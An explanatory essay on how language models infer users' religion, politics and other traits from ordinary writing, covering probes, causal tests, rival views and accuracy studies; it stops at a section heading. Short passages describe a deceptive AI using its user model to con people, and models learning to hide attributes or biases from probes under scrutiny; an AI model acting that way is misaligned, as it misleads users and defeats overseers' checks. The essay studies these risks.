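# Language models silently inferring beliefs and values from ordinary writing

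## How writing reveals its author and what it means for a model to use that

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, continue text by estimating which word comes next. They can often also estimate attributes of a writer, such as religion, political leaning, age, gender and social background, from text that never states them. This is called attribute inference. It relies on cues, which are anything in the text that correlates with an attribute without stating it, such as a slang word, a topic or the mention of a festival.

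Such an inference may stay inside the model, or it may change the answer the writer gets, which is called implicit personalization. Some of this is clearly useful. In an example from the 2024 essay *Language Models Model Us*, a model should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics postgraduate. But two people who ask for the same thing may also get answers of different quality without knowing it.

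### Traits in word counts and Likes

Psychologists were inferring traits from word counts well before language models existed. Pennebaker and King counted words by category in diaries, college assignments and abstracts, and found that neurotic people used more words for negative emotions. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) used Facebook messages from 75,000 volunteers to find which words distinguished people, instead of starting with preset categories. For people outside its training data, the program identified gender correctly 91.9% of the time, and its age estimates correlated with real age at 0.84. Personality was much harder to predict, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.42. The cues were mundane, such as teenagers writing "homework" and men writing "my wife" where women more often wrote "husband" without "my".

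Beliefs can be predicted even without text. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used only the Facebook pages that 58,466 American volunteers had "liked". Their model scored 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans and 82% at telling Christians from Muslims. Each score is the chance of correctly sorting a random pair with one person from each group. Christians made up 90% of the religion sample, so a program that always answered "Christian" would be right 90% of the time but score only 50% on this measure.

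Fewer than 5% of the users in the gay group had liked an explicitly gay page. The prediction relied on popular pages such as Britney Spears, each only moderately informative. Withholding a fact is therefore not enough to keep it private. Kosinski and colleagues distinguish between the data a service records and what someone can predict from it.

Such correlations arise because people befriend people like themselves, settle among them and pick up their habits, as *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains. The older methods needed new labelled examples for every attribute. Language models learn the correlations from general web text, and a simple prompt is enough to get a guess.

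### Why predicting the next word rewards knowing the author

Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, adjusts the model's internal weights so that it gives more probability to the word that really came next. (Strictly, the unit is a token: a word or a piece of one.) The text comes from millions of authors, and the procedure contains no instruction to profile any of them. But authors differ in what they write next. For a model that is unsure who is writing, the best prediction is a weighted average over the possible types of author:

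P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author type | text so far) × P(next word | author type, text so far)

Suppose half the authors in a collection are Catholics who continue "On Sunday we went to" with "Mass" 30% of the time, and the other half do so 2% of the time. Without evidence about who is writing, a model should give "Mass" a probability of 16%. If an earlier paragraph about a first communion makes it 90% likely that the author is Catholic, that probability should rise to about 27%. A model that makes this adjustment predicts better over the whole collection than one that does not, so training pushes models towards making it.

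Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the argument in a toy world. He generated an "incoherent encyclopedia" of 10,000 short articles, each by a single author. One type of author believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network to predict the text without telling it which type of author wrote each article. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for one type of author, 89% of the articles it wrote matched that type's beliefs.

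Real text can produce the same effect. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the hidden ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

The toy world makes the theory look stronger than it would in ordinary prose, because author type is nearly the only thing there worth learning. In ordinary prose, grammar and topic mostly determine the next word. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate pictures of an author, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still treats the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate the people in their data as a hypothesis. What holds for the author of an essay also may not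 hold for a person typing in a chat window. Developers train a pretrained model again to hold conversations, and *Language Models Model Us* raises the possibility that this second stage creates a special role for the current user.

### Looking inside a model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Part of a layer moves information between tokens, and part works on each token separately. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. By the later layers, the activation for "sunset" carries information about the whole message before it as well as the word itself.

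An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, and the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but is not a universal law. Three tools rely on this approximation.

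A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. To build one for religion, researchers gather texts by people whose religion they know, record the model's activations h on each text, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates the groups. If the probe works on new texts, the attribute is decodable. Researchers usually check this by training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, because a probe that also does well on those has learned nothing about religion.

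Steering adds to the activation along a direction v, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation takes away whatever part of the activation lies along a direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In both cases the researcher lets the model carry on from the altered activation and watches what happens to the output. Neither tool is clean. Steering can move several concepts at once. And if ablation leaves the answer unchanged, that does not prove the model had no use for the attribute, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, it may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path. (Concept erasure is a more thorough relative of ablation, and natural language autoencoders translate activations into English sentences.)

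### Five claims about one recipe question

Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "My cousins are staying for the fasting month. What can I make before dawn that will keep everyone full until sunset?" People who say a model "knows" this writer is Muslim might mean any of the following.

1. A reader could guess the attribute from the text.
2. The model guesses it when someone asks.
3. The attribute is decodable from the model's activations when nobody has asked.
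4. The model uses the attribute in producing its answer.
5. The model verbalizes that use, in its answer or its visible reasoning.

Most readers would guess that the writer is Muslim. A model asked outright might still decline to speculate about a stranger's religion, even though the text reveals it.

Another model, asked to guess the writer's religion, replies "probably Muslim" at once. It may have inferred this only because it was asked, so the reply doesn't show that religion played a part in how it processed the recipe question. *Language Models Model Us* treats a confident guess as a sign that the model probably represents the attribute internally, but confirming that requires looking inside the model. Even then, a probe for religion may have learned only to detect mentions of fasting. Testing it on messages from non-Muslim hosts with fasting guests would reveal this.

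Even if a valid probe finds "Muslim" in the activations while the model is writing its recipe for lentils and eggs, the recipe could follow entirely from the hours the writer gave. The model uses an attribute only if changing its representation of that attribute, and nothing else, would change the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that activations hold much information that never reaches the next-word prediction. Being able to decode an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

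*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses, though for the truth of statements and not for a personal attribute. The study used a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and split those activations into 16,384 features. The features the probe weighted most and the features the model's answer was most sensitive to overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to rank the features, removing the shared features still flipped more answers than removing the probe-only ones, but the difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%), so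 the first figures overstate the separation.

Finally, the model might use the attribute without mentioning it. For example, it might suggest an omelette without bacon and explain only that eggs are filling, but include bacon when a researcher alters its representation of the writer's religion.

An item on the list does not always require the one before it. A model could state an inference without using it, for example by writing "since you are Muslim" above a recipe it would have given anyone. A representation can also affect an output even though probes barely detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this, as well as the reverse, in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping certain activations changed the count although probes recovered little from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from activations that no longer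 affected the output.

### Two routes from cues to answer

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. For the recipe question there are two chains:

writer's religion → cues in the message → model's representation of religion → answer

writer's religion → cues in the message → what the message asks for → answer

In the lower chain, the model never infers a religion. It follows "before dawn" and "until sunset" as constraints on a meal, as any competent cook would. These phrases also act as a proxy, a feature that correlates with an attribute and can produce the same group differences without any inference. During that month, Muslims would get more recipes for food that lasts until sunset than other users would, and an auditor who only compared recipes across religions could not tell which chain caused the difference.

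Statisticians distinguish total effects from indirect effects, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows how to apply this distinction to a neural network by treating every activation as a variable in a causal diagram. The total effect of changing a variable is the combined result along all routes, and an indirect effect is the part that travels through intermediate variables. Altering a cue in the writing and comparing the model's answers gives the total effect. Whether the model personalizes on religion depends only on the part of that effect that passes through its representation of religion.

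### Implicit personalization as a causal effect

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, gave the first formal definition. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American, for whom the answer is brown. "Colour" suggests someone in Britain, whose football is black and white. In their structural causal model, the text X feeds two hidden variables, the meaning S and the user's inferred background B, and both feed the answer Y. The graph has the shape of a diamond. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ such that

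P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting B directly rather than observing users who happen to differ in background.

In 2024 Jin and colleagues considered interpretability research unable to find B inside a model and set it, so they proposed an "indirect intervention" instead. The researcher writes a question in the style of one background, rewrites it in the style of another while keeping the meaning, and collects an answer to each. A statistical test over many such pairs then checks whether the answers differ by more than chance. For scored answers, the test randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large an average gap chance alone would produce. For free text, it checks whether the typical similarity between paired answers falls below a preset threshold, so the result depends partly on the threshold chosen. This is an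 early example of a counterfactual test, which compares outputs on two inputs that differ only in a cue or attribute.

They ran it on three problems. On 1,650 questions in American and British wording, all seven models they tested gave answers that differed between the two. When a user first stated a false belief and then asked an unrelated factual question, GPT-4's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than when the user stated a true one. They report a difference in essay quality for only one model, Alpaca, across prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners. But by their own figures, five of the other models also fall below the stated significance threshold on at least one pair of styles, although the gaps are mostly small and point in different directions.

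The essay prompts also show how hard it is to rewrite a request without changing its meaning. In one original, the writer is told to agree or disagree with a statement and to give specific reasons. The African-American English version replaces the request for specific reasons with a question about why "you say that". A weaker essay in reply could be due to the vaguer instruction rather than to who seems to be asking. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may alter the meaning. They also acknowledge that the background they assign may differ from the one the model infers, which would make the measured effect too small. They add that a model might identify a background without using it, and their test would miss that.

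Another weakness of the diamond is that it allows only two routes from text to answer, so any effect that doesn't go through the text's meaning counts as background. But "colour" could make "black and white" more likely just because the two occur together in British text, without the model representing the user as British. Steering and ablation are closer to the intervention in the definition because they change the representation and leave the text alone. They need a direction that represents the writer's background and little else, and a probe can score well without finding one.

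## Four views of what models do with what they infer

Researchers disagree about why a language model's answers vary with how the user writes, and about whether this is wrong. Two rival views address the cause. On the profiling view, models infer who is writing and adjust their answers to that person. On the text view, models respond to topics and wording, and groups get different answers because they write about different things. The other two views address whether models should make inferences about users. Supporters of the dashboard view want models to keep making inferences, but to show them to users and let users correct them. Supporters of the rights view think that inferring a belief someone chose not to disclose wrongs that person, whatever the model then writes.

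### The profiling view

A person's gender, ethnicity and place of origin influence their choice of words, and learning to predict text should make a model sensitive to these traits. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) argue from this that the sensitivity carries over into advice. They choose questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor or whether an employer may track a worker's phone. They measure whether a model's answers are consistent across users, not whether they are correct. If the answers vary with the user's identity, the model is giving different people different facts.

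Kearney and colleagues attribute differences in models' answers to "automatic and hidden implicit inferences" of users' identity, which they consider harder to catch than bias triggered by a stated identity. The usual counterfactual test changes a name or another explicit detail, so it misses any effect of how a person writes. The weak step in their argument is concluding that the model inferred users' identity because its answers varied with it. They did not analyse which cues mattered, and they acknowledge that some users may have said who they were.

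Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, argues that language models reflect people's inferred politics back at them. Unlike a search engine, which retrieves text that a reader can trace to a human author, a language model generates new text, which Tam says is based partly on an internal picture of the user. The model can reflect a user's politics without anyone intending it, because developers train models to satisfy users, the training text is full of partisan argument, and the model represents the person it is answering. Each choice is defensible, but Tam argues that together they reinforce what people already believe, and that reversing any one of them would not stop it.

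Tam accepts that people also adjust what they say to their listeners, but sees two differences. Human speakers share a world with their listeners, whereas a model infers what its user is like from statistical regularities in text. Listeners also know that speakers adjust to them, while most chatbot users cannot see the model doing this.

### The text view

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, accept that groups get different answers and dispute the explanation. Their argument has roughly this form:

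1. The earlier part of a conversation influences a model's later answers, even on unrelated matters.
2. People in different groups tend to choose different topics.
3. A model that reacted only to topics would therefore still give the groups different answers on average.
4. Models are poor at working out who is writing from a realistic conversation.
5. So inferred identity is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences.

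Suppose 30% of younger users and 10% of older users have discussed a job hunt, and a model suggests a salary $1,000 lower to anyone who has. Younger users will then get suggestions that are $200 lower on average than older users get, because the topic acts as a proxy for age even though the model hasn't estimated anyone's age.

Steps 1 to 3 show only that topics could produce such gaps. Step 4 has to show that the rival explanation is unlikely, which is why the accuracy of models' guesses matters to a dispute about causes. Neplenbroek and colleagues have a second argument against profiling. If cues worked by letting the model infer who is writing, then stating the group outright should shift answers in a similar way, but they cite earlier work in which the two effects differ. This argument is weaker than it looks, because developers have tried to train models not to react to stated identities.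 That training may not extend to cues, so the two effects could differ even if the model does infer identity.

Researchers also dispute how large the gaps are. With enough conversations, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that, except on salaries, Kearney and colleagues focused on the direction of differences rather than their size.

The differences can still be harmful. Neplenbroek and colleagues call them a cause for concern because people get different advice and the reason is hard to spot. But if the text view is right, the remedy is different. In the salary example, making the model ignore age would not change the $200 gap. Developers would have to stop an earlier chat about job hunting from influencing the salary suggestion.

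### The dashboard view

Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that in 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in her native Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it began addressing her as a woman. She might not have noticed the assumption in English, where "you" has no gender.

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards showing, among other things, the user model, meaning whatever a language model's internal state encodes about the person writing to it. They make a fuller case in *Dashboards for AI* (2025). Their first premise is that neural networks contain representations of the world, including the user, that people can interpret. They admit that this is controversial, but they need only a weak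 form of it, since displaying a few important features could help even if the rest of the network remained obscure. Their second premise is that simplified readings of a machine's state are useful, as a speedometer is to a driver.

The case for showing users what a model infers about them, instead of removing it, also depends on some tailoring being welcome. Explaining gravity at a child's level is one example. A man asking what to wear to a party may also want the stereotypical answer for a man, and be annoyed by suggestions of dresses. For such users, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that a good design may give them control and understanding instead of automatically eliminating all bias. They argue that asking the chatbot why it answered as it did is no substitute, because models give convincing but spurious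 accounts of their own reasoning. Their prototype therefore reads the chatbot's model of the user from its activations and lets people change it.

In a passage that Weaver quotes, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposes that companies operating models tell people what a model "believes" about them and let them correct its mistakes. The Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes a further suggestion, that people could try to insist that the model "believe" something different. Zittrain's example is a car dealer's chatbot that works out during a friendly conversation how much a buyer is ready to spend, an estimate that helps only the dealer if it stays hidden.

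Displaying a model's inferences also has drawbacks. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that some inferences may be useful to the model but better left off the screen. A programmer might take offence at an estimate of their skill, for instance, and automated guesses about gender cause many problems. They suggest applying an old test for speech: is it true, is it necessary, is it kind? Chen and colleagues add in a footnote that giving individuals the biases they want may conflict with giving answers that serve society. A user who set the dashboard to their own party would be choosing to have their views reflected back at them, which Tam warns about.

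Showing users what a model infers about them also does little about a worry in *Language Models Model Us*, which compares a deceptive AI system to a con artist. Keeping someone's trust through a long deception requires knowing what that person will find believable, so a more accurate user model would make such a system more dangerous. The system could also deceive the user before they checked a dashboard.

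### The rights view

In its strong form, this view is that inferring a belief someone has kept to themselves wrongs them even if it has no further consequences. One philosophical defence is that if X-raying a person's safe to learn what is inside violates their privacy, then using an algorithm to predict the contents about as reliably should too.

The best-known legal proposal, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), is more limited. It concerns companies that profile people from large collections of data, and it starts from a gap in European law. They say inferences are "economy class" personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. On their reading, the European Court of Justice has let people use data protection law to check the information used in an assessment, but not to contest the assessment itself. For example, an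 exam candidate can check that the script on file is complete, but must go elsewhere to dispute the marking.

People usually can't foresee what their data will reveal, because the data look unrelated to what is inferred from them. They therefore lose control over how others see them, and may censor themselves as a precaution. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the burden should fall on whoever draws the inference. Before drawing a "high-risk" inference, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt call this a "right on how to be seen".

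The scope of the right would depend on an ambiguity in how they define "high-risk" inferences. In their introduction, an inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, *or* if it is hard to verify and feeds into an important decision. Later in the article, they join the two conditions with "and". Suppose a chatbot infers a user's religion and uses it only to choose a recipe. The first wording could cover this as an invasion of privacy, but the second, read literally, would not, because choosing a recipe isn't an important decision.

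Either way, the proposal conflicts with the idea that disclosure is enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that explaining a decision does not justify it. By that reasoning, a dashboard reading "Muslim, 80%" would show users the service's estimate without showing that the service was justified in making it.

Later writers apply the argument to AI models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that privacy law assumes there is an identifiable record that a person can ask to see, correct or delete. But a model can infer something sensitive about a person from mundane data about other people, even if no such record existed beforehand. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) makes a related argument that American law defines harm in a way that leaves people little ability to see or challenge what systems infer about them.

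In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022), the philosopher Jakob Mainz defends an "Inference Principle" that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Someone who posts a school photograph, for example, has no privacy complaint against a viewer who works out which school it was. Inferences from illegitimately obtained information may still violate privacy, and using an inference to discriminate could still be wrong for other reasons. The principle seems to permit chatbots to infer a good deal, because users send their messages voluntarily. A defender of the rights view could answer that a user who asks for a recipe gives the service permission to read the message only to provide the recipe.

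The strong form has a harder problem with language models, which may encode an author's attributes before anyone asks for them. If encoding a belief is itself a wrong, a model may wrong people just by processing what they write. If the wrong begins only when the model states or uses the belief, "whatever the output" no longer quite describes the view.

### Can anyone prove that an attribute is gone?

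A developer who promises that a model ignores a user's religion needs a way to show it. Kearney and colleagues recommend comparing answers across users before deployment, which can reveal differences in the answers but not their cause. To find the cause, researchers examine the model's internals, but they disagree about how much this can prove.

The optimistic view is that a model cannot act on an attribute it has inferred unless its activations carry that information in some form. Researchers can therefore train a probe to find the direction that represents the attribute, steer along it to confirm that it affects the output, then ablate it and retest the model. Tam describes partisanship as a feature that researchers can precisely locate and steer, and proposes using the same tools to measure how well possible corrections work. Viégas and Wattenberg add that a person reading the internal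 state has an advantage even over a very capable system, because the system may not be able to easily access that reading.

Sceptics reply that such an edit may remove only what the tool can detect. Much of their case comes from Tam, who lists three ways a political lean could survive ablation. The lean could be spread through the model's weights instead of lying along one direction. It could occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only one. Or later layers could rebuild it from a redundant copy or from a nonlinear combination of other features.

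Two numbers in an activation, each either +1 or −1, can illustrate the last possibility. Suppose the signs match for Republicans and differ for Democrats, with both versions of each pattern equally common. The average for each party is then (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't reliably tell them apart. A later layer could still recover the party by checking whether the signs match.

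Training against a probe could make matters worse. If developers reward a model whenever the probe finds nothing, the model may learn to store the attribute in a form the probe misses, and the probe would no longer show whether the attribute is there. Viégas and Wattenberg ask, without answering, whether a system could learn to fool the readout. Weaver reports that some participants at a 2025 Harvard workshop feared that models would hide their biases once they knew they were under scrutiny.

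Each side in this dispute has to prove something different. One successful intervention can show that a model uses an attribute, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every other form in which the model might store that attribute. A guarantee that a model has stopped inferring someone's religion has to meet this stricter standard to be useful. A dashboard can be useful without meeting it, provided its controls change the answers as intended.

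The table shows the answer each position needs on the main points of dispute.

| Crux | Profiling view | Text view | Dashboard view | Rights view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** are the guesses right? | Often enough to create consistent group differences | Rarely, in realistic conversations | Often enough to be worth showing, with users correcting the rest | No particular answer: correct guesses expose people and wrong ones misrepresent them |
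| **Unprompted inference:** do models guess when nobody asks? | Yes | No, or too weakly to matter | Yes, in a form that a display can read | Yes, if ordinary chats are to count as violations |
| **Size of effect:** how much do answers change? | Enough to matter in medicine, law or politics | Any size, if topics explain it | Enough for users to want control | Any size, even none |
| **Cause of effect:** what changes the answers? | Inferred identity | Topic and wording | At least partly the user model, or adjusting it would do nothing | No particular answer |
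| **Acceptability:** may a model infer an undisclosed attribute? | Not to change facts that are the same for everyone | No particular answer | Yes, if users can see and correct it | No in the strong form; in the legal form, high-risk inferences need justification first |
| **Removability:** can developers take the attribute out? | Yes, if removal is to be the remedy | No particular answer: topics would still cause gaps | Not necessary, if users can adjust it | Yes, or the model must never infer it |
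| **Verifiability:** can anyone confirm the result? | Yes, at least by tracing a gap to inferred identity | Yes, at least by separating topic from identity | Yes, at least that the display matches what the model uses | Yes, including proof that the inference is absent |

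## How accurately models infer politics, religion and personal traits

Researchers measure accuracy by giving a model text from people whose attributes they know and asking it to guess those attributes. Accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to worse than always guessing the most common answer, depending on the attribute, the text and the people. These tests measure what a model can infer when asked, which is the ability an employer or a political campaign would exploit.

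### Personal traits from Reddit comments

The best-known early test is *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and asked nine models to guess eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was right most often about sex (97.8%) and least often about income (62.5%), and it was right about age 78.3% of the time.

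In the paper's example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. Ordinary anonymization leaves such cues in place. After a commercial tool stripped place names and other identifying details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

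GPT-4 scored 85.5% on favourable material. Staab and colleagues drew comments only from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that they considered likely to reveal personal attributes. They labelled the profiles by reading them, with the subreddit names in view and a search engine for the hardest cases, and kept the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. They rated about three quarters of their original labels 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of difficulty. The score therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when those readers had reached an answer. It leaves out attributes that a person's comments gave no clue to, and if the readers and the model relied on the same false stereotype, their shared error counted as a correct answer.

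The profiles are too sensitive to publish, so nobody else can rerun the test on the same people. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) used a new set of Reddit comments, collected and annotated by the same method. *SPARC* (2026) describes two alternatives. RedDust labels more than 300,000 Reddit users based on statements they made about themselves, and SynthPAI contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people. Neither set is a random sample of writers. People who announce their age or job may write more revealingly than others, and an invented 60-year-old may sound more stereotypical than a real one.

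### Telling Republicans from Democrats

Politics was not among the eight attributes. Lee and colleagues tested it in March 2026, using two groups of Americans. The first group was 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats from Debate.org, a debating site where users could state their party on their profile. They had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories such as Politics, Religion and Music.

Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues used behaviour instead, sampling 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative were well received by other members, and 1,000 from r/democrats. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, discarded any from those two communities, and combined each person's remaining comments into one text per subreddit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the subreddits into the same 23 categories. For both sites, the researchers counted everything outside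 the Politics category as general text.

To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers guessed the party of 50 commenters and were right 85% of the time on average. The comments they read came from the two partisan communities, where party is easiest to see, so this result is weaker support for the labels than it seems.

The models were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released the same year. Each read one text at a time, answered "Republican" or "Democratic", and gave its confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues report the results as macro F1. For each party, the calculation combines precision (the share of guesses naming that party that are right) with recall (the share of that party's members the model finds):

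F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the two parties' F1 scores. If a model correctly labels 62 of 100 Republicans and 62 of 100 Democrats, its macro F1 is 0.62, the same as its accuracy. Random guessing scores about 0.5. A model that always answers "Democratic" scores only 0.33, because its F1 score for Republicans is 0.

From a single general text, GPT-4o scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.606 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.595 and 0.520. Lee and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on word counts from Debate.org. It scored 0.612 there, about the same as GPT-4o, which needed no such training.

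GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence rating was lowest, and scored above 0.8 on those where it was highest. Lee and colleagues therefore took a vote among only the model's most confident guesses about each person. This raised GPT-4o's score to 0.799 on general Reddit text and 0.685 on Debate.org. An average Reddit user had about 21 general texts, of which only 2.4 counted in the vote. The result thus depends much more on recognising the two or three most revealing texts than on adding up faint cues over a long history.

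Models infer people's politics more accurately from writing on some subjects than on others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from what people wrote about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 it scored from politics, and close to 0.7 from science and health. Scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites, which suggests that it reflects the subjects more than the models. Scores tended to be higher for subjects whose wording resembled political debate or whose participants also argued about politics.

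Lee and colleagues also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing a given word. Words with high average confidence included "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" in texts about cars and "Taylor Swift" in texts about music. The average was low for "penny", "foods" and "space". Democrats used "Taylor Swift" much more than Republicans did, but both parties used "abortion" about equally often. For words like "abortion", the model must have relied on what people said about the subject, since the mention alone reveals little.

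The "general" text included some political text, since its News category contained r/FOXNEWS and its Society category contained r/MarchAgainstNazis. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise political text and removed whatever it flagged. On the remaining Reddit text, GPT-4o scored 0.578 from a single text and 0.722 from its most confident guesses. Llama's pooled score was slightly higher, at 0.745. The models could therefore still infer politics from apparently non-political text, but GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its original margin over chance. This comparison is rough because the check used only half the users. Some political text probably also survived the filter, which scored only 0.673 at telling political Reddit text from the rest.

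Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4o's lead over older classifiers grows when they pool guesses, but they weighted only GPT-4o's guesses by confidence. They pooled the older classifiers' guesses by simple majority because, they say, these classifiers give no confidence scores. Logistic regression does produce a probability with each answer, so they could have weighted its votes too. When both sides use a simple majority on general Reddit text, GPT-4o leads the best older classifier by only 0.642 to 0.619.

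Everyone in the study was also a declared or active partisan, and the models had only two answers to choose from. Scores would probably be lower for people with weak or mixed loyalties, who are missing from both samples.

### Why more text helps less than it should

In theory, even weak guesses should add up quickly. Suppose a model guesses someone's party correctly from 62% of texts, and the person has written 25 of them. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is right whenever at least 13 of the guesses are right:

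Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.62ᵏ × 0.38²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.89

A 62% guess would become an 89% guess.

But one person's texts are not independent. A Democrat who hunts, drives a pickup and goes to church may look Republican in every subreddit, and a majority vote across those texts only strengthens the wrong answer. Suppose the model is right 74% of the time about half of all writers and 50% of the time about the other half. Its average over single texts is still 62%. With a majority vote over 25 texts per writer, it gets nearly everyone in the first half right and about half of the others, or about 75% overall. More texts would hardly raise that figure.

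In Lee and colleagues' filtered Reddit data, a plain majority vote raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.578 to 0.613 and lowered Llama's from 0.528 to 0.502. A vote over 21 independent guesses, each with a score of 0.578, would reach about 0.76.

This pattern could arise if the models give the same answer whenever a text reveals little about its writer. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to invent profiles of people from a name or a group label. When the names indicated only a gender, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, described 999 of 1,000 invented people as liberal. If GPT-4o and Llama have a similar default when they read a comment about gardening, a majority vote would count it 20 times, while a vote restricted to confident guesses would mostly exclude it. Lee and colleagues did not test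 this explanation, but it fits the much larger gains they got from using confidence.

### What a score has to beat

*Language Models Model Us* avoids one weakness of the Reddit test by comparing guesses with what people said about themselves. GPT-3.5 read an average of 300 words from people's 2012 dating profile essays and guessed five attributes. The right-hand column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

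| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50.4% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60.2% |
| Education | 79% | 55.6% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66% | 53.2% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

GPT-3.5 had similar results for age and sexuality. Compared with always guessing the most common answer (right-hand column), it did somewhat better on age but far worse on sexuality, because 93% of the sample were straight and it too often guessed otherwise. The essays still contained some information about sexuality. After the model's probabilities were rescaled to match how often each answer was correct, they predicted sexuality better than the population shares alone.

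Explicit clues explain little of the accuracy in inferring gender. Excluding profiles with words that indicated the writer's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on school essays about set topics.

A badly chosen baseline can also make weak results look strong. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments by people who had stated their personality type and sometimes their age, gender or country. They used a small model to convert more than a million comments into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on those lists. They did not test a language model's guesses. They report "lift", the gain in macro F1 over always guessing the larger group. Gender had the highest average lift (0.254), followed by living in the United States (0.248) and being under 25 (0.242). Lift for the four personality traits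 ranged from 0.204 to 0.226.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. In an evenly split sample, always guessing one group gives a macro F1 of 0.33, so a coin toss, which scores about 0.50, already has a lift of about 0.17. A lift of 0.25 would mean a score of about 0.58, close to what Lee and colleagues got from single texts. Agarwalla and Sayer also searched for promising combinations of trait and subreddit before the final run, which raises the averages. Their ranking of traits is still plausible, since the older Facebook research also found personality harder to predict than gender or age. They also conclude that large language models may have a greater capacity for such inferences, but they are extrapolating from much simpler programs.

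### Religion and moral values

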